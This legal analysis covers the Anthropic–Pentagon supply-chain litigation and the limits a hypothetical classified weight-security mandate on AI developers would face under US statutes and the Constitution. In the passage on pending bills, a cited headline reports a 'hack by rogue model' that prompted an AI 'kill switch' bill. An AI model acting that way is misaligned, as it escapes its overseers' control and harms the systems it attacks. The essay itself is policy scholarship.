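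On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The majority found ample support for the view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* decision on the Oregon wind farms, dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

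The two results rest partly on different statutes. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but it lets an agency act first when an urgent national security interest makes that necessary. The panel upheld the immediate exclusion under that exception, as Morse (2026) explained in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* But on the constitutional claims, the courts reached opposite conclusions about the same events. The government can fairly say that replacing Claude takes months even when the danger is immediate. Still, it is hard to see why officials who had negotiated with Anthropic since the previous autumn could not have sent it a four-page unclassified memorandum and waited a few days for a reply.

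Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, so the exclusion under section 4713 remained in force even though Lin had struck down its counterpart.

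## What limits a classified security mandate on AI developers would face

None of the government's measures in 2026 ordered AI developers to meet a secret security standard, but an agency could try to impose one. Suppose an agency fears foreign spies will steal model weights, the files that hold a trained AI model. It gives five AI developers 90 days to meet a classified standard for protecting their weights. It shows the text only to employees with security clearances, forbids the companies to reveal anything about the order, and threatens to fine any company that fails to meet the standard.

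No court has ruled on anything like this hypothetical order, so predictions about it have to be drawn from rulings on other subjects, such as airports, broadcasters and wind farms.

### Finding a statute

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. TSA can issue emergency directives to railways because section 114(l)(2) authorizes them. No AI statute grants a similar power over developers, so an agency would have to rely on an older, more general law. The president cannot supply the missing authority by executive order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In May 2026, when compulsory vetting of AI models was under discussion, a Lawfare article found the legal authority for it unclear.

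The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, already lets the government give orders to private companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in Title I of the Act. One lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The other lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence requires, and make companies accept contracts. The agency could present its standard as one of these conditions, allowing developers to keep supplying AI services if they guard the weights.

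Both powers concern who gets a company's products, whereas the hypothetical order would tell a company how to look after its own files, without buying or allocating anything. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. The Act's regulations also let a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The statute's conditions suggest a concern with shortages, since the president must find a material scarce, critical and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

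A court would probably hold that this title of the Defense Production Act does not authorise the order. President Biden used a different part of the Act, on gathering information, to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. An agency could probably use that part to ask developers how they protect their weights, even if it could not tell them how to do it.

Most of the Act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress had extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and a stopgap funding law then extended it to the December date, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. A House committee has approved, by 41 votes to none, a bill that would renew it for five years but let the president use the Act's first title only in declared emergencies and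 disasters.

### The emergency powers act after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 looks broader. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, the Act lets the president "regulate, direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

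In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that these words did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not normally include a power to tax them, and that Congress names tariffs when it means to allow them. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency or president can exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. There, Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes and quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

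The ruling hurts the agency less than it might seem to, because an instruction to lock up computer files is regulation in the ordinary sense and raises no revenue. The major questions doctrine may not help the developers either. Roberts's group stressed that tariffs belong to Congress alone in peacetime, and left room for a different answer on other powers that touch foreign affairs. Three dissenting justices would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs cases at all. A security order to five companies is also a much smaller matter than tariffs on the whole world, though the government could weaken its own argument on this point by insisting that the fate of the country depends on AI.

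The Act's words about foreign property are a more serious obstacle, because the weights belong to an American company even if the threat comes from abroad. The agency could point to the developer's foreign shareholders or customers, but shareholders own part of the company, not its files, and customers usually buy only the use of the model. If a foreign minority stake were enough, the president could manage the internal affairs of nearly any large American company after declaring an emergency. The justices who decided the tariff case would probably resist that reading, whatever their reasoning in that case. The Act fits better where a foreign party has an interest in the weights, for instance when a developer stores a copy in a foreign company's data centre.

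### Export controls as a partial answer

Export control law offers the agency its best chance, because it covers model weights more clearly than it covers remote use of a model. Rozenshtein notes that a Biden administration rule briefly put some weights on the control list before the Trump administration withdrew the rule. The Commerce Department could require a licence before any foreigner, including a developer's own employee, can access the weights, and grant it only to companies that meet the classified standard. Most developers would need the licence because they depend heavily on foreign researchers.

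But a licence condition would bind only developers that need a licence, whereas the hypothetical order is an unconditional command. A developer with no foreign staff near the weights and no copies abroad would need no licence and could ignore the standard. The agency might reply that lax security lets foreign spies steal the technology and send it abroad, but that argument treats the victim of a theft as an exporter. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether "export" can mean that, and it probably cannot. The developer would still have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, because the export statute excludes most APA claims.

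Congress did not design the export statute for secret rules. As Moloney notes, it calls for a "transparent, predictable" and timely system. A company could cite this statement of policy in its brief but probably could not enforce it. The statute also requires a comment period in the process for identifying emerging technologies, although it then lets the agency impose interim controls by a letter to one company. A court might accept such a letter for a few months but grow more sceptical if the agency never began the public process.

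Several pending bills would give the government clearer powers. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create federal oversight of advanced AI. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require developers to report unauthorised access to model weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports penalties of up to $20 million per violation. An earlier Senate proposal would require powerful models to undergo government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would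 push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Unenacted bills are weak evidence of what existing law means, but a developer would certainly cite them, since their sponsors evidently thought new legislation was necessary.

Officials can use a power as a threat even when its legal basis is doubtful. Baker observed that simply having a legal authority available sometimes gives officials enough leverage to get what they want by consultation. The law firm HSF Kramer made a similar point about the June export order, suggesting that companies may get faster results by negotiating than by suing. The agency's weak claim to authority would therefore matter only if a developer were willing to go to court. The remaining questions assume that the agency has the authority it needs, perhaps because Congress has passed a new law.

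### One rule or five separate orders

The agency would probably describe its mandate as five orders, one for each company. The APA requires public comment for rules but not for orders that settle particular cases. Each letter names its recipient, and the agency may have picked these five developers because of what it knows about them.

The developers would answer that the five letters set the same standard, apply only to future conduct and cover every leading company in the industry. The D.C. Circuit treated the airport-worker requirement in *City of Billings* as a rule even though TSA had imposed it by amending each airport's security programme. A short list of recipients also does not turn a rule into an order, because the APA defines a rule to include statements of "particular applicability".

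Two Denver tax cases show why the agency might not want to win this argument. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged certain landowners for paving a street, based on how much each had supposedly benefited. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and the Court held that individual owners were not entitled to a hearing. If the agency says it judged each developer on its own facts, its case looks more like *Londoner*, and it owes each developer a chance to dispute those facts. If it says it set a general standard, it avoids five hearings but needs an exception from the public comment requirement.

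A court would probably treat this as a rule, because the standard is identical for all five companies. The result could be different if the agency had inspected each company's systems and then written a different standard for each one.

Under the APA, an agency also does not have to publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register if it names everyone subject to the rule and serves the proposal on them personally. This is practical in a small industry, and the agency could have sent a draft to the five companies first. It would still have had to let other interested people take part, and the judges in *City of Billings* were concerned about the workers whom TSA had left out. Here, those left out would include cloud companies that store the weights, researchers who need access to them and smaller developers who expect to come under the standard later.

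### Which exception could excuse public comment

The procedural limits on a classified mandate depend on the statute the agency uses. Export controls have their own exemption from notice and comment. The Defense Production Act replaces the APA's procedure with a similar one, requiring the government to publish regulations and take at least 30 days of comments. An official may waive these requirements only for a temporary regulation, if urgent and compelling circumstances make compliance impracticable, and must publish the reasons. A wholly secret regulation would have trouble meeting those terms.

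The emergency powers act has no such provision, so the agency would rely on the APA instead. It would first claim that guarding model weights against foreign intelligence services is a military or foreign affairs function. This claim is more plausible than it was for railways, because the armed forces use some of these models and a stolen copy could help a rival army. But the order regulates what private companies do in American buildings, and a court that accepted the claim would have to explain why an order to a chip designer or a bank would not also qualify. The developers probably have the stronger argument, unless the standard covers only models that the military uses.

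Good cause is more promising for the first order. If the agency had intelligence that spies were already inside one developer's network, waiting months for comments would be reckless, and the court in *Jifry* accepted a less specific danger. The agency would need to state its finding in the order, and *Sorenson* suggests that judges would want evidence for it. But good cause weakens with time, and *Grand Trunk* would be little help because it rested on TSA's special exemption. An agency without such an exemption could probably justify a single short order, but would find it much harder to renew it year after year without seeking comments.

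Nor would secrecy alone excuse the agency, which could take comments on a public outline as the nuclear commission did.

### Whether telling cleared staff tells the company

Under the duty-to-publish law, the fines could depend on whether each company had actual notice of the standard. The agency would argue that a company knows things only through its employees. It showed several of them the full text, far more than the clerk at Oakland airport gave John Gilmore. Ordinary law also usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties.

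The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely cited summary of American agency law, makes an exception to that ordinary principle: an employee's knowledge does not count as the employer's if the employee owes someone else a duty not to pass it on. The cleared employees owe the government such a duty. An employee in the Washington office may have read that the weights must stay on an isolated network, but be legally unable to tell the engineers in San Francisco why they should spend a large sum on building one.

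No reported case seems to settle whether a company has notice of a directive that only some of its employees are cleared to see. The answer probably depends on who those employees are. If they include an executive who can approve the spending and the engineers who will do the work, a court would probably find that the company had notice. It probably would not if the only cleared employee were a policy adviser who could tell nobody. The agency chose to limit the audience, so it would have difficulty blaming the company for the consequences.

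The shortage of people eligible for security clearances is a practical problem. Foreign citizens generally cannot hold an American clearance, and many of the skilled employees at leading AI companies are foreign citizens. Clearing a new employee also takes time, which makes a 90-day deadline harder to defend when applied to a company that starts with few cleared staff.

### Fair notice before a fine

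Even a company that has the text of a directive may not be able to tell what it requires. The main modern authority on unclear rules is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), which concerned swearing at two televised awards shows and seven seconds of partial nudity in a police drama. When the programmes aired, the Federal Communications Commission's policy was more tolerant of brief lapses. The broadcasters won because the commission changed the policy in 2004 and then applied the new one to the earlier broadcasts. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that rules must be clear so that people know what the law requires and can comply, and so that officials do not enforce it arbitrarily. The commission had pointed to a remark about nudity in a 1960 statement, but the Court thought an isolated and ambiguous line was not enough to support a fine.

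An industry appeals case, *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), is closer to the hypothetical. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $25,000 for adding a step to its disposal of toxic chemicals. The D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of its own rules but cancelled the penalty because the company could not have worked out that reading from the rules or the agency's other statements.

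The agency's reply would start from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Supreme Court said that rules for businesses can be less precise than others, partly because a business can read them in advance and ask officials what they mean. The agency would argue that five sophisticated developers with cleared staff can call and ask. That is a fair answer if the agency replies promptly and in writing, but it fails if the explanations are classified above the staff's clearance.

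Whether a court would uphold a fine would probably depend on how the standard is worded. A requirement to keep weights on machines with no internet connection is clear, and a court would uphold a fine for ignoring it. A requirement to resist theft by "the most capable adversaries" is unclear if the agency keeps its assessment of those adversaries secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray raised this problem about the classified test in Executive Order 14409, noting that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. That scheme is voluntary, so the uncertainty is only an inconvenience, but if the government could fine developers for failing the test, they would have grounds for a constitutional objection.

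The fine also needs its own legal basis. The export and emergency statutes provide for civil penalties, but the Defense Production Act makes wilful violations of its first title a crime. Criminal liability would strengthen the demand for clarity and raise again the question that the judges avoided in Gilmore's case. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing such an order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. For a developer unsure of its reading of a secret text, this is safer than acting on that reading and risking a penalty.

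### Seeing the reasons

The agency would argue that a general rule gives nobody a right to an individual explanation, and that its reasons are secret intelligence. Revealing which developer's defences spies have tested could show those spies how the government is watching them. The agency would very probably win on the classified material.

The agency would have a weaker case for withholding the rest of its evidence. A security standard also rests on engineering judgements, public reports of past thefts and estimates of cost, much of which is or could be unclassified. A proposed fine would take a particular company's property, so under *Ralls* the agency must show that company the unclassified evidence and listen to its reply. A company that faces only compliance costs has a less certain claim to this process, because courts do not usually treat the ordinary expense of obeying a rule as a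 loss of property that requires a hearing.

Several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are based in California and could sue there. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Al Haramain charity would apply, so the agency would have to consider providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the classified material. If the agency classified every reason, the developers could also cite the D.C. Circuit, which refused to uphold a finding against the drone maker DJI when the whole explanation was blacked out. The court would probably order the agency to disclose its unclassified reasons and try to summarize the classified ones.

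A developer would still need to show that withholding the reasons for the order made a difference. Anthropic did so against the Pentagon, but the Al Haramain charity could not. A developer might be able to prove that the required system would make its model weights easier to steal, or that the flaw behind the order existed only in equipment it had already replaced.

### Speaking about the order

The ban on disclosure covers both the content of the standard and the existence of the order. The government has a strong claim to keeping the content secret. Cleared employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits from a book he published without the review he had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter* ruling also allows restrictions on disclosing what a company has learned from the government in confidence.

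A developer's chief executive may not have signed a secrecy agreement and may know only that an order exists. The agency would need a law like the one on national security letters to bar that person from discussing the order, and it has none. The developers would also argue that a ban on speech about one subject faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, and that everyone already knows AI companies try to protect their weights.

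The agency's one good argument for keeping the order's existence secret is that announcing that five companies must improve their security within 90 days could encourage spies to steal the model weights before the deadline. A court might accept this argument, but it would lose most of its force once the companies had finished the work. A court is therefore more likely to allow a long or permanent ban on disclosing the order's details and, at most, a short ban on acknowledging that it exists.

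### Who pays

Complying with a classified mandate could cost a developer a great deal in isolated networks, guards and slower research. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and a developer might claim that the mandate takes its model weights.

The government's best precedent against a takings claim is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. The owners sought compensation and lost because the government had restricted the use of the mines without taking possession of them. If a complete shutdown was not a taking, an order that requires a developer to guard its model files but lets it keep selling their output is unlikely to be one.

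When a rule only restricts the use of property, courts generally apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A developer could show a heavy cost, and perhaps that nobody expected a secret standard when it built its systems. But it would still have a valuable model, which the order would make harder to steal, so its takings claim would probably fail.

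A takings claim is much stronger if the standard requires the developer to hand something over. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. An agency that demanded a copy of a model's weights for testing and then shared it with a competing laboratory would risk owing the developer a very large sum.

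Procedural rules would also probably force the developer to challenge the order first and seek compensation afterwards. The Court of Federal Claims, which handles large compensation claims against the federal government, cannot hear one while the developer has another suit pending over substantially the same facts. To claim compensation, the developer would also normally have to accept that officials acted within their authority, which it would be denying in its challenge to the order.

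Customers may also have claims, for example if the new security measures interrupt a service the developer had promised them. If the order is issued under the Defense Production Act, section 707 protects the developer from liability for obeying it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* calls this protection a critical part of the system, and section 707 is among the few sections that do not expire with the rest of the Act. A developer acting under another statute, and forbidden to mention the order, might have to break a contract without telling the customer why.

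### The contract route

Thousands of companies already follow classified security requirements, mainly under government contracts. The rules are in 32 C.F.R. part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. A company that needs classified information for government work must find a sponsor, usually the agency that wants to hire it. The company signs a security agreement, and the government checks its ownership and clears its key managers, including the senior executive and the security officer. Each classified contract comes with instructions on what to protect and how.

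This arrangement avoids most of the problems with the hypothetical order. The operating manual is public, and only the details of particular projects are secret. The senior executive has a security clearance, so someone who can authorize spending can read the requirements. The APA exempts matters relating to contracts from notice and comment, although a separate statute requires comments on significant procurement regulations. The company has agreed to secrecy and can include the cost of security in its price.

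Congress has chosen this route for AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it acquires. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework will become part of defence contracting rules and the department's cybersecurity certification scheme, and will bind contractors who develop or host AI for the military. A neighbouring section requires a security policy for AI systems used within the department, covering risks such as tampering with training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

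A contract covers only a company that wants the work. It may also protect only the copy of a model that the military uses, while an identical copy for commercial customers sits on less secure machines, which a thief would target instead. The government could require a contractor to guard every copy, which seems reasonable because the stolen file would be the same. It would have more trouble controlling what the company says about the rest of its business. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health charities to adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme.

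The law also limits how officials can punish a refusal. They can hire another supplier, but Judge Lin's ruling in the Pentagon case suggests that they may not label a company a security risk because it criticised the government's terms. The D.C. Circuit's contrary ruling leaves it unclear how much protection a reluctant contractor has. Contract terms are still the quickest lawful way to impose a classified standard on developers that already sell to the military, but they cannot bind a developer that sells only to the public.

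### What would make a mandate easier to defend

The agency would help itself most by asking Congress for a statute that expressly covers model weights, specifies who may set the standard and authorizes fines. *Learning Resources* shows that the Supreme Court may reject a large power that a president infers from general statutory language. Judges give an agency more room when Congress has expressly authorized it to act in an emergency, as in *Grand Trunk*.

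With that authority, it could issue a public rule with a classified annex. The rule would specify which developers are covered and what kinds of protection they need, perhaps separate networks, limits on who can copy the weights and regular attempts by outside testers to steal them. The annex would hold details that would help a thief. *Public Citizen v. NRC*, the nuclear case, supports this model because the judges could review the public part without revealing the rest. The airport workers' case supports taking comments on the public rule from people other than the companies that must obey it.

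Each developer would need enough cleared people to act on the annex, including an executive, an engineer and a lawyer. *Al Haramain* supports access for a cleared lawyer, but *Twitter* shows that a lawyer who passes the security checks may still be denied access. A statute or regulation should therefore guarantee that access in advance. The agency should also write an unclassified summary, more specific than the one in *Khalid*, that the cleared staff can give to their colleagues.

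Before fining a company, the agency would do well to answer its questions in writing, warn it and give it time to comply. This follows from *Fox* and *General Electric*, and it would barely hinder the agency, since the purpose is to protect the weights. If the agency also sent the company its unclassified evidence, as *Ralls* requires, it would learn of any mistakes before the case reached a judge.

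Someone other than the official who sets a standard could check whether a developer meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for AI models and decide which models pass it. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and do not depend on developers for funding. Officials would still make the final decision. No ruling requires an outside assessor, but judges weigh extra safeguards of this kind under *Mathews*. An independent report would be particularly valuable where the company cannot see all the evidence. Preparing one would take time, so an agency facing an attack in progress might have to act first and commission the report afterwards.

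A ban on disclosure would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covered only details that would cause harm if disclosed, and if it expired unless an official justified it again. The Ninth Circuit upheld the gag orders that accompany national security letters partly because the government must show that they are still necessary.

The mandate should expire too, given the doubts in *Grand Trunk* about running a permanent programme by emergency directive. A one-year limit would leave time to take comments before any renewal. It would also make officials check the annex against new attack methods, since a security standard for AI systems could be out of date within a year.
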